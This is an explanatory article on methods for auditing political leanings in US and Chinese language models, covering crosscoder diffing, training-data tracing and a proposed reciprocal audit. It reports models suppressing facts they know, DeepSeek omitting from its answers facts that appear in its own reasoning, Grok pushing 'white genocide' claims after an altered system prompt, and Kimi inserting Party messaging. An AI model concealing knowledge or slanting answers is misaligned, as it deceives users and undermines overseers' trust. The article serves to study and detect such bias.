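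Answers that annotators disagree on are worth publishing in full, with each annotator's reason. Suppose one annotator marks an answer biased because it says a tribunal never ruled on the South China Sea. The tribunal's published ruling settles that dispute, and the auditor can correct any label that conflicts with it. If an annotator instead objects that an answer gives too much space to China's reasons for rejecting the ruling, no document can settle the disagreement, so the auditor should keep both labels and calculate the result each way.

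## Finding political differences inside models without a question list

Most audits start with questions that someone has to think of. Auditors rarely question assumptions that everyone around them shares, so a test that pairs Democratic and Republican requests can overlook what both parties believe. Taking topics from a rival country's press helps, but only with subjects that someone has already raised. Auditors can also run the same text through two models and compare their internal activity, looking for anything that one has and the other lacks.

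Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, did this with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Bricken works at Anthropic, and Jiralerspong did the research through the company's fellowship programme.

### One vocabulary for two models

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. A single number seldom means much by itself. Researchers generally assume that a concept corresponds to a pattern across the whole list, called a feature, and that the activations at any token are roughly the sum of a few features at different strengths. To find these features, they train a small additional network to build a large dictionary of them and to reconstruct each list of activations from only a few entries. This limit,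 known as sparsity, tends to produce features specific enough for a person to interpret.

Activations from two models can't be compared number by number, because the same position in the activation vector means different things in each. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary of features for both models. Each feature has one pattern for Llama and another for Qwen, so a taxation feature, for example, can help reconstruct both models' activations when the text is about tax.

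Ordinary crosscoders are poor at finding what only one model has. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more feature. A feature that only Qwen uses would reduce the error in reconstructing Qwen's activations by 5 and do nothing for Llama's, while a feature that both models use would reduce each error by 3. These numbers are invented, but they show why training favours the shared feature, which saves 6 in total. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model and left the rest shared. Training minimises this loss:

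L = Σ ( ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² ) + αL_aux

Here x_A and x_B are the two models' real activations at the same point in the text. The reconstruction x̂_A uses only model A's reserved features and the shared ones, and x̂_B uses only model B's reserved features and the shared ones. Each squared term is the total squared difference between a model's real activations and their reconstruction, and Σ adds these up over the training text. The last term, weighted at α = 0.03, discourages features from falling out of use. A feature reserved for Qwen can't reduce Llama's reconstruction error, so training doesn't push it to fit both models.

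The researchers used 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. The models split text into tokens differently. One might process "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9", so the researchers matched stretches of identical text and took the activations at the last token of each. The dictionary had 131,072 features, of which about 200 could be active at a time. The researchers reserved about 6,550 of the features (5%) for each model.

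### What strengthening and weakening the features did

Nobody labelled the training text as political. A Claude model described each feature from the ten passages that activated it most strongly. The researchers found a feature they named "CCP alignment" among Qwen's reserved features, along with narrower ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama's reserved features included one for "American exceptionalism", the belief that the United States is uniquely great.

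To find out what a feature does, they used steering, which adds the feature's pattern to the activations while the model writes:

x′ = x + c·s·d

The pattern is d, and s is the greatest strength it reached in the training text. The researchers choose c. Setting c = 1 adds the feature at strength s, and a negative c weakens it.

| Feature and question | Normal answer | Feature weakened | Feature strengthened |
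|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment: the significance of 4 June 1989 | Declines | Describes the protests, the use of the military and civilian casualties (c = −1.5) | Says the government aimed to maintain stability and unity (c = 2) |
| CCP alignment: Hong Kong's democratic status | Gives Beijing's account | Adds that a 2021 change restricted who can stand for election (c = −0.5) | Repeats Beijing's account and praises the National Security Law (c = 1.5) |
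| American exceptionalism: the nation at the pinnacle of human achievement | Lists Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada | No interpretable effect reported for this feature | Praises the United States under seven headings, including human rights (c = 0.5) |

Claude also scored answers to 30 questions for each feature. Strengthening a feature raised the score of the model it came from and had almost no effect on the other model.

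The researchers then checked whether they had found general features for propaganda or national pride. When they strengthened the CCP feature and asked Qwen about controversies in other countries, it began to write about the Communist Party. Llama, with its exceptionalism feature strengthened, described the United States when asked to describe China, India and Italy. Each feature therefore seems tied to one country. But the Llama examples used strengths of 4, 10 and 5, far beyond anything in the training text, and the answers became repetitive. These examples help identify the feature's subject, but they are weak evidence of how Llama normally describes Italy.

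The evidence is stronger for Qwen because weakening its feature changed the answers, so the feature must contribute to what Qwen normally writes about Tiananmen. For Llama, the researchers showed only that adding the feature can produce boasts. Its normal list of leading nations didn't include the United States, so there may have been little exceptionalism to remove. Llama might also represent the same attitude with several features, in which case weakening one would do little.

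The questions could explain part of the difference. Qwen's covered subjects that embarrass Beijing, such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and the treatment of government critics. Llama's included some that invited praise, such as "Is the United States the greatest country in the world?" The scoring also differed. Qwen got 3 out of 5 for alignment with Beijing when it refused a sensitive question, while Llama's scale measured belief in American superiority. Nobody asked Llama about Guantánamo Bay or civilian deaths in drone strikes with its feature weakened, so the effect on those answers is unknown.

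### How an auditor's blind spots can return

Anthropic's announcement of the research, *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), presents the CCP feature as an example of an "unknown unknown". But according to the paper, Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected to find the ideological features because Rager, Wendler and colleagues, in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), had searched for subjects that a DeepSeek model refuses to discuss. They were surprised by a feature found in a second comparison, which controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

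Selecting which features to examine also reintroduced human and American judgement. About 9,260 of the reserved features in the Llama–Qwen comparison were interpretable, too many for the researchers to study individually, so they had Claude flag those related to potentially harmful content, using a checklist that included censorship, prejudice, violence and deception. Claude flagged 602, mostly about general safety subjects such as sex, violence and hacking. The researchers' detailed list for this comparison has nine political features, five of which had clear effects when strengthened.

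A checklist like this is likely to catch Chinese censorship and miss an assumption that seems harmless to an American. If Llama had a feature for treating American naval patrols as lawful, Claude might have described it accurately without flagging it. Adding a Chinese judge model would help, as it does when scoring answers. People from both countries could also read all the descriptions and mark any that a reader in the other country would dispute. At ten seconds each, the 9,260 descriptions would take one person about 26 hours.

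Descriptions can also mislead. Claude described the feature behind "CCP alignment" as terms about human rights issues, dissent and persecution in China, which is closer to what the Party's critics write about. The researchers named the feature for what happened when they strengthened it. An auditor with only the description might have concluded that Qwen was unusually attentive to human rights.

The method also can't reveal an assumption that both models represent in the same way, because that assumption would be among the shared features. Comparing one Chinese and one American model might therefore miss the leaning towards American values that *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found in both countries' models. To look for it, an auditor would also have to examine the shared features, which make up about 90% of the dictionary.

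### False alarms and repeat runs

Most of the reserved features don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Some of the Llama features with the maximum exclusivity score concern hiking trails and severe winter weather, and one of Qwen's concerns building materials. Both models also had reserved features for hacking instructions and sexual content, although they refuse such requests in similar ways. An exclusive feature has no direct equivalent in the other model, but that model may still represent the same concept differently.

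False positives come partly from the design, since the researchers decide how many features to reserve before they know how many real differences exist. They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. A crosscoder with reserved features recovered more of the 102 than an ordinary one did, but generally produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because they intend the method as a first screening, in which missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one.

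All five training runs with reserved features produced a CCP feature, and four produced an American exceptionalism feature. The narrower Chinese features appeared less reliably. Even the descriptions of the five CCP features varied, and one also covered North Korea's government. A single run of an ordinary crosscoder produced a broad feature for authoritarian regimes and none for American exceptionalism.

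The second comparison found another CCP feature, in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. This supports the earlier finding but is not an independent replication, because DeepSeek made that model by further training the base model of Qwen3-8B. The researchers reported no American exceptionalism feature in GPT-OSS-20B, so they have found one in only one American model.

All four models are small by current standards. The method also requires access to a model's weights, which creates an imbalance when comparing the two countries' best models. Outsiders can examine leading Chinese models that are open-weight this way, but not Claude or GPT-6.2 unless Anthropic or OpenAI gives them access. Anthropic said in March 2026 that it had not yet applied the method to frontier models.

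### Later searches

No other team seems to have repeated the Llama–Qwen comparison. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) later applied the design to a non-political subject, how a model learns to use tools during training. Thirty-six of its 48 crosscoders had reserved features.

The closest political follow-up is Wu and Che's *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026). They built a dictionary from four models, fitted Qwen2.5-7B to it, and looked for features in what the dictionary failed to reconstruct. These included a group for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order before individual rights. Steering the group changed how often Qwen refused political requests and used law-and-order arguments, but did not affect 100 unrelated control prompts.

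Three of the four reference models were American and the fourth was French, so the result shows how Qwen differs from a Western group. Wu and Che describe the finding as relative to their panel, not as a property of Qwen alone. The dictionary left 73% of the variation in Qwen's activations unexplained. Some of that may be technical, because a similar dictionary that did include Qwen still left 53% unexplained, more than for any other model in that dictionary's panel. A mirror-image study would examine what a dictionary built from four Chinese models fails to explain in Llama.

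Other researchers look for differences using only the models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. Another model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped the ones that recurred. They then used 500 new prompts to measure how often each difference appeared and how reliably it identified the right model. For example, a difference in harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of cases, but whenever it appeared, it correctly identified the model trained to give risky financial advice.

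This method measures how often a difference appears, which a crosscoder doesn't, and it works on closed models. But it missed a model trained to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption never appeared in the answers. It could miss a political assumption for the same reason if few of the 1,000 prompts touched on the subject. An auditor could use both methods, looking for possible differences in the crosscoder's features and then measuring how often they appear in the answers.

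### From a feature to mirror questions

A feature for a country's official views doesn't show which way a model will lean in practice. *PowerBench* (2026) measured how often 24 models refused requests that would shift power between countries. For every type of request, American and Chinese models showed bias in the same direction between the United States and China, although the researchers had expected the bias to follow the developer's country.

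An auditor who finds a political feature should therefore treat it as a suggestion for a behavioural test. People from both countries can first read the passages that activate the feature, without knowing which model it came from, and write down the claim or assumption the passages share. Qwen's lending feature, for instance, concerns the accusation that China traps poor countries in debt. The auditor could then ask models whether loans from Chinese state banks make poor countries dependent on Beijing, and whether loans from the International Monetary Fund make them dependent on Washington.

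The two main features from the Llama–Qwen comparison also need each other's questions:

| | About China | About the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Invites praise | Is China the greatest country in the world? | Is the United States the greatest country in the world? |
| Raises misconduct | How has China treated detainees in Xinjiang? | How has the United States treated detainees at Guantánamo Bay? |

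With 15 questions of each kind, the auditor would ask both models all 60 without steering and collect five answers per question from each model, for 600 in total. The questions should be new, not reworded versions of the passages that revealed the feature, and the scoring should treat refusals the same way for both countries. If Llama's answers praise the United States no more than they praise China, the exceptionalism feature has little effect on these questions, even if the steered answers were dramatic.

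Repeating the 600 answers with the feature weakened would show whether it contributes to any leaning the test finds. The auditor should also check a sample of ordinary requests. Suppose Llama favours the United States on 12 of the 15 American praise questions, but the same assumption appears in only 4 of its answers to 1,000 ordinary requests. The leaning would be real, but most users would seldom encounter it.

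## Establishing what causes a measured leaning

Weakening a feature can show that it contributes to a model's answers, but not how it got into the model or whether anyone wanted it there. Calling a leaning censorship or propaganda makes a claim about its cause, which a score alone can't support.

### Five causes of one score

Suppose a model describes China's courts more favourably than other models do. Chinese law may require this, or the company may have chosen it. Its training text may have been full of praise for the courts. The model may have inferred that its user wanted praise. Or the courts may deserve a better description than other models give them. The same five kinds of cause could explain a favourable account of American courts.

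| Cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Companies under the same law show the same leaning, and it grows after the law takes effect | Companies under the same law differ widely |
| Developer's own choice | Internal instructions, training examples written for the purpose, or a sudden change after an update | Unconnected companies' models lean the same way |
| Training text | Changing the text changes the leaning while post-training stays the same | Changing the text makes no difference |
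| Adaptation to the user | The leaning moves with the stated asker or location while the weights stay the same | The leaning is the same whoever asks |
| Accurate reporting | The claims match records that neither country disputes | The model contradicts itself across languages, or changes its verdict when the countries swap roles |

A leaning in one answer can have several causes. If a company deletes criticism of the courts from its training text because the law requires it, the legal duty and the altered text both contribute to any resulting leaning. An experiment on the text can show where the leaning entered the model, but showing why requires documents or a comparison of several companies.

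Comparing a model's answers across languages is a useful check on accuracy. China's courts are the same whichever language the question is in, so a model that praises them in Chinese and condemns them in English can't be right both times. The difference could still come from the text available in each language or from the model adapting its answer to the likely reader.

### Chinese state media in American models

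Waight and colleagues provide the best evidence about training text, in six studies that follow Chinese state media from the web into commercial models. They began with 530,694 newspaper articles traceable to government scripts and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set built from web pages. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences.

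About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, while documents about football or the weather matched at close to the average rate. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a company that blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

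Outsiders can't search the American companies' training data in the same way, so the team took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of the state-coordinated articles and gave commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases common on the Chinese web. Their training data probably included the articles or copies of them, though this alone doesn't show that the articles affected the models' political leaning.

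The retraining experiment with an open Meta model, in which scripted news made the answers friendlier to Beijing, tested for such an effect and included two comparison groups. One copy of the model was trained on Chinese news that the state controlled but had not scripted, with similar topics and dates, and another on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and the scripted news had the largest effect. After training each copy on 64,000 documents, the researchers asked it in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The copy trained on web pages answered yes, as the original model had. The copy trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

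Some of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general, and the scripting adds to it. The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in a commercial model, because the news came late in the retrained copies' training, and later text tends to have more influence. The team repeated the experiment on a newer Meta model but can't say how closely either version resembles what OpenAI or Anthropic does.

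As the experiment predicts, the commercial models answered questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. ChatGPT showed the same pattern when answering 822 real requests that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, so the researchers' own questions did not cause it.

The last study was the original cross-country audit, which the team later repeated on GPT-5.5. It tested four older American models with 4,941 prompts about 37 countries, and found the same link between a less free press, as scored by the World Press Freedom Index, and local-language answers that favoured the government. The pattern remained when the researchers compared the local-language answers with Spanish or Chinese ones instead of English. It appeared only in questions about the country itself, so the languages of countries with a controlled press don't simply produce more flattering answers about everyone.

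This is still a correlation. People in such countries may censor themselves online, or a model may infer that the user is local and adapt its answers. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. Their case is strong for China, where the experiment supports it, and weaker for the other countries.

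All the commercial models in these studies were American, and no Chinese law required their makers to please Beijing. Good Authority reports no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past. A model can therefore lean towards a rival country's government without anyone intending it.

A developer's country can still matter a great deal. In a comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China on 99% of the prompts in both languages. Both models had probably been trained on Chinese state media, so its presence in the training data can't explain the gap, although DeepSeek may have used much more of it.

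The paper has no equivalent study of text from the US government. Researchers could search English training data for wording from State Department and Pentagon press releases, then retrain a model on those releases and test whether its answers become more favourable to the US government. Another study in the paper, of official vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, suggests that institutions other than state media can also influence models.

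### Training text or post-training

These results are compatible with Bladon and Bent's finding that preferences between countries appear in post-training, because the two teams varied different things. Waight and colleagues changed the pre-training text and gave every copy the same post-training. Bladon and Bent compared models before and after their makers' post-training, with the pre-training text already fixed. Each team found an effect of the stage it studied, but neither compared the size of that effect with the other stage's.

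The two studies also measured different behaviour. One judged models' written answers about China's leaders and institutions, and its experiment used Chinese prompts. The other made models choose between two countries in invented disputes, and its main results come from English prompts. A model could call China a democracy in the first study and still side with the United States over a downed aircraft in the second.

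The retraining experiment suggests how training text could produce the pattern that Bladon and Bent found. The researchers judged each copy only after post-training on general instructions in English. The differences between the copies came from the Chinese text, but they appeared in the answers of models that had learned to follow instructions. Bladon and Bent can't rule out the same explanation for the models they tested. They also can't tell whether a company wanted the preference or produced it by accident while training the model to be helpful or cautious.

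Pre-training and post-training are also less separate than their names suggest. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that Alibaba used earlier Qwen chat models to filter the pre-training data for Qwen 2.5 and to write some of it. A preference from one generation's post-training could therefore enter the next generation's base model, though Bladon and Bent found no clear preference in the Qwen 2.5 base model.

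Some developers publish a copy of the model from each stage of training, which lets researchers see when a tendency appears. Most of this work uses OLMo, an open American model family. OLMo's post-training starts with sample answers, moves on to preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and ends with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

When a tendency appears during training depends on the tendency. For OLMo, Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the training data and the base model's answers, which rose only to 0.96 after training on sample answers, although each figure rests on only eight issues. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured more general biases, whose share rose from 17.8% in the base model to 35.8% after training on sample answers and 51.5% by the end of training. The part it classes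 as deep stayed close to its original 9.8%.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found a much more sudden change. One model's preference for harmless options stayed flat until preference optimisation, then jumped. A sister model went through the same training stages without developing the preference. Its preference pairs compared the quality of reasoning, while the first model's compared the behaviour of a chat assistant, so the content of the data seems to matter more than the stage.

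These studies show that "bias comes from post-training" and "bias comes from the data" are both too general, and that auditors have to trace the cause of the particular leaning they measured. None of the studies tested for a preference between countries.

### An experiment that would separate the two

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) use a design that could settle whether a measured leaning comes from pre-training or post-training. They took two base models and two sets of post-training data and trained all four combinations, three times each, to see how much the results varied by chance. They studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same post-training data did, so pre-training was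 the main source of those biases.

A political version could use two copies of one base model, one with Chinese state media in its text and one without. Each copy would then receive either general post-training data or a Chinese company's own. The scores here are invented, and higher means more favourable to China:

| | General post-training | Chinese company's post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Text without state media | 0 | 1.0 |
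| Text with state media | 0.6 | 2.0 |

State media text alone adds 0.6 to the leaning and the company's post-training alone adds 1.0, but together they add 2.0, which is 0.4 more than their sum. That 0.4 appears only when both are present, so it can't be attributed to either one alone. An auditor could say that the text accounts for 30% to 50% of the leaning and post-training for 50% to 70%, depending on how the shared 0.4 is divided.

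The team would need to ask its questions in both Chinese and English, and to use both written answers and forced choices. Otherwise, the result might again reflect only one study's method. A mirrored version would use US government text and an American company's post-training data, and measure favourability towards the US government. The main obstacle is that companies in both countries rarely publish their post-training data. Outsiders could write substitute data, but only a company could run the experiment on its actual product.

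### Answers that a model can give but usually doesn't

An auditor can sometimes rule out ignorance as the cause of a measured leaning. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions, ten times each, on subjects such as Tiananmen, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs. The models often denied or evaded the facts but occasionally gave them correctly. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but were trained to suppress it.

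Occasional correct answers don't prove that a model was trained to hide what it knows, because a model that had read both Beijing's account and independent ones might give either without such training. A more persuasive result is that when the researchers asked the models to judge whether their own answers were false, they did almost as well as an uncensored model. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) also cites a comparison of DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers, in which sensitive facts appeared in the reasoning but were missing or changed in the answer.

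The researchers selected the 90 questions from a larger set by choosing those that one Qwen model had answered least accurately, so the results don't show how often Qwen misleads people in general. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini provided the reference answers and a Google model checked them, so any mistake or assumption that the two American models share would count as fact.

The same kind of evidence exists for an American model. In the Oversight Board's test, as Osmonbekov reports, Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five requests for a flyer criticising Xi but fulfilled the other two, so it was able to write one. Its reasoning for nearly all its refusals about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia cited laws against insulting the monarch or other criminal restrictions. In both countries' models, such results show that the model withholds something it could provide, but not whether a government,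 a company or a badly tuned safety rule is responsible.

### Four companies under one law

If Chinese law alone explained the leaning, Chinese models should behave alike. In April 2026 CEIAS tested this by asking four of them the same 40 questions about each of 37 places, including Taiwan. The questions ranged from food to human rights, and most had nothing to do with China. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 according to how far unnecessary material about China had displaced the subject, and a 2 or 3 counted as a failure.

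When asked about sensitive topics in other countries, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 switched to Chinese Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi soon turned to China's peaceful development under the Party's leadership. The switch depended on the topic, and it made little difference whether the country was friendly to Beijing. Questions about cuisine or geography didn't trigger it unless they concerned Taiwan.

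| Model | Failures on the ten most sensitive topics, English | Same topics, Mandarin | Failures on questions about Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 50% |

CEIAS thinks the behaviour probably stems from China's AI rules. The rules may well be part of the reason, but they can't explain why Kimi failed three times as often as Qwen in English, because they apply to all four companies. That difference must come from something that varies between the companies or their services, such as training data, post-training or system prompts. The rules better explain the results on Taiwan, where three of the four models failed at least 87% of the time, though shared training text could also produce those results.

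GLM's jump from 8% to 62% in Mandarin also has two possible causes. The model may be drawing on Chinese text, or adapting its answers to a presumed reader in mainland China. Asking in Mandarin on behalf of a company in Singapore would help separate the two.

CEIAS asked each question once in each language and reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts. A host can add its own system prompt, so the study can't show whether the messaging comes from the weights. Running the published weights with no system prompt would show whether it does.

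The study also had no American or European model for comparison. In *PowerBench*, American and Chinese models were both more willing to help people from other countries take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from them. If the researchers had tested only the Chinese models, hostility in Beijing would have been an obvious explanation. The equivalent check for the CEIAS questions would be to count how often an American model, when asked about Brazil's foreign policy, ends up describing Washington's instead.

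### What xAI and Google admitted

The clearest case of a developer changing a model's politics comes from an American company, xAI. On 14 May 2025, its chatbot Grok began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to IT-Online, the company said the change violated its policies and promised to publish its system prompts so that the public could review every change.

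The circumstances support the company's account of the leaning's cause. The sudden start fits a new system prompt better than new training text. Adaptation to the user and accurate reporting are both unlikely causes, because people had asked about unrelated subjects. No American law required the response.

The motive is much less clear. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved, and "unauthorised" is the company's own description. If Moonshot blamed a burst of Party slogans on an unnamed employee, an American auditor would probably ask for the record of edits and approvals. xAI's explanation needs the same evidence. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders check later incidents if the published version is the one in use, but it does not reveal changes to the weights.

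A company can also cause a leaning on purpose and make it stronger than it intended. Waight and colleagues cite Google's 2024 suspension of Gemini's pictures of people, after users publicised historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive images. Google said the tool would sometimes "overcompensate" for diversity, according to the Associated Press headline they list. Kimi's digression about Australia could have a similar cause, if Moonshot trained the model to be safe on Chinese politics and the training also affected its answers about other countries' politics. This is only a hypothesis, because CEIAS had no explanation from Moonshot comparable to Google's.

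## Setting up a test written by both sides and applied to both

An American reader may doubt Moonshot's account of Kimi because the company has an interest in the result, and a Chinese reader may doubt xAI's account of Grok for the same reason. Auditors have interests too. A reciprocal test uses questions and scoring rules from both countries and applies them all to both countries' models, so neither side has to trust the other. None of the audits described so far works this way, and there may be no published example between the United States and China. The procedure below is therefore a proposal that combines parts other projects have tried separately.

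### When opponents design a study together

In an adversarial collaboration, an approach prominently advocated by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, scientists who disagree design one study to test their competing predictions. *Keep your enemies close* (Clark, Costello and colleagues, 2022) argues that the usual safeguards, such as publishing a plan in advance, can't stop researchers from choosing definitions that protect their own theory. For example, publishing CAISI's list of Party narratives in advance would not have made its measure less one-sided, but a Chinese co-author would probably have objected to the list.

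Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 people who had worked on 18 adversarial collaborations. Twenty-nine replied, representing 13 of the projects. Most rated the result as better than their other work, and nobody rated it as worse. Serious personal conflict was rare, and 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, although nine of them only in the right circumstances.

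The projects seldom converted anyone. About 34% of respondents reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. None said the results had favoured the opponent. Kahneman was blunter in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, saying, "People don't change their minds." The opponents usually gained a better idea of when each side's theory holds. An American and a Chinese team should probably expect something similar, such as agreement that a model favours Beijing on Taiwan but not on trade.

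These projects tend to stall early, when the opponents have to agree on definitions and methods. In one case they gave up on a joint paper and published separately. The survey almost certainly makes the method look easier than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a project responded. Two of the survey's three authors also advocate the method.

Respondents advised choosing opponents who are open-minded and respectful. That advice is awkward for a test between rival countries, because a Chinese team of people Americans find congenial might finish the project without raising the complaints Beijing would. Isch and colleagues also recommend including senior people with a stake in the dispute and junior people who are less committed. To follow this, each team could include at least one member who sincerely defends its government's position on the main disputes.

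### Who takes part

The closest precedent for recruiting the teams is a red-teaming challenge, in which people deliberately look for a system's faults. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran it with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence in late 2024. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine Asia-Pacific countries, and another 308 people from seven countries took part online. Each of the nine countries had a partner institution, and China's was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

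Before the testing, the experts voted on which biases mattered most in their own countries. The Indian group put caste first, a category missing from the American benchmark the organisers started from. The Chinese group put national identity first, and its examples were mostly Western stereotypes about Chinese people. These choices are a good argument for letting each side write its own questions. But the challenge was about social stereotypes, not politics, and none of its four models was Chinese. A Beijing institute was willing to join this multinational test of AI bias, but that doesn't show it would join one about Xinjiang.

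A reciprocal test needs an American team, a Chinese team, and a third team from a country such as Singapore or Brazil to run the models and settle disputes. The national teams should have the same mix of skills. At talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent mainly technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

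Governments could sponsor the test. Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan made a related proposal in CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, shortly before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. They want the United States and China to test any AI system used in nuclear, military or crisis decisions before deploying it. The tests would look for country-specific bias, as well as a tendency to escalate and vulnerability to hostile prompts. Neither government would have to share model weights, source code or classified data. The proposal doesn't cover ordinary chatbots.

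The two governments have since agreed to talk about AI, though mainly about risks other than political bias. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), they planned to share testing methods in a dialogue launched around Trump and Xi's November meeting, and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. MacCarthy and Schonander want such talks to cover only narrow technical problems, such as cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable software. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, would also start with extreme risks.

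Political bias would be a much harder subject for officials, because each delegation would be negotiating over how to score its own government's claims. Universities are more likely to succeed. If even they can't work together directly, each national team could publish its questions and scoring rules separately, and the third team could run both sets on every model. The teams would lose the benefit of arguing over definitions, but the result would still be two-sided.

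### From the first definition to the published result

The teams first agree on what counts as bias, and they record refusals, falsehoods, side-taking and omissions separately. They should also agree on some borderline cases. In Singapore, in-person participants flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. The acceptance rate varied a lot between countries, partly because people disagreed about what bias was. The annotators also found it hard to judge answers when their only options were "harmful" and "not harmful". One disputed answer suggested cities in Bihar to a Bihari man looking for a partner. A participant flagged it as insufficiently inclusive, but the organisers thought it might just be sensible advice.

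Each national team then writes the hardest questions it can about the other country's government and, for each one, a mirror question about its own. A team could cheat by writing easy mirror questions, so the other team should be able to reject any that are too soft. Questions about events with no fair counterpart stay unpaired.

Translation needs the same scrutiny. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two models in ten languages, run by AI institutes from eight countries and the European Union. The institutes translated about 700 English prompts into nine languages and found that literal translation was not good enough. For example, an English name left in a Japanese prompt could weaken the test. In a reciprocal test, native speakers on both national teams should approve each question in both languages.

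The teams have to settle the scoring rules before anyone sees a result. Lucia Melloni, a neuroscientist who has worked on adversarial collaborations about consciousness, told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that the key is for opponents to agree beforehand that the methods are a good test of their theories. But rules written without seeing any answers will have gaps. The institutes' annotators found cases that fitted none of their labels and had to add a "not applicable" category partway through. The teams could avoid such midway changes by first running a pilot of perhaps 20 questions, which they would then discard.

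The third team runs every question on every model and gives the models codenames before judges from both countries score the answers. The organisers in Singapore also used codenames, but each participant wrote different prompts for each model, so nobody can tell from the results which model was most biased. The institutes, however, used the same prompts for both models. Australia and Japan also repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether a different technical setup changed the results. In a reciprocal test, each national team could retest a sample of the other's models in the same way.

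With 200 questions, two languages, five attempts and four models, the judges would have 8,000 answers to score. If one person from each country also labelled a tenth of them, at two minutes per answer, each would need about 27 hours. That is a modest amount of work, but IMDA found annotation the most difficult part of its project, and more than one annotator per country would be better.

The teams should commit in writing to publishing the results, whatever they are. Several respondents to Isch and colleagues recommended such an agreement, and one described leaving areas of open disagreement in the final paper. A reciprocal report could print each disputed answer with both teams' scores and reasons, and let each team add a statement that the other can't edit.

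The joint tests are good precedents for dividing up this work, but not for cooperation between rivals. Neither the United States nor China was among the listed participants, and the tests covered harms such as privacy violations and violent crime. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise on AI agents, in which Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and France and South Korea ran their own variations. Countries that broadly agree on what fraud is can share that work fairly easily, but American and Chinese teams would have to share it while disagreeing about whether Taiwan is a country.

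### A biased model or a biased question writer?

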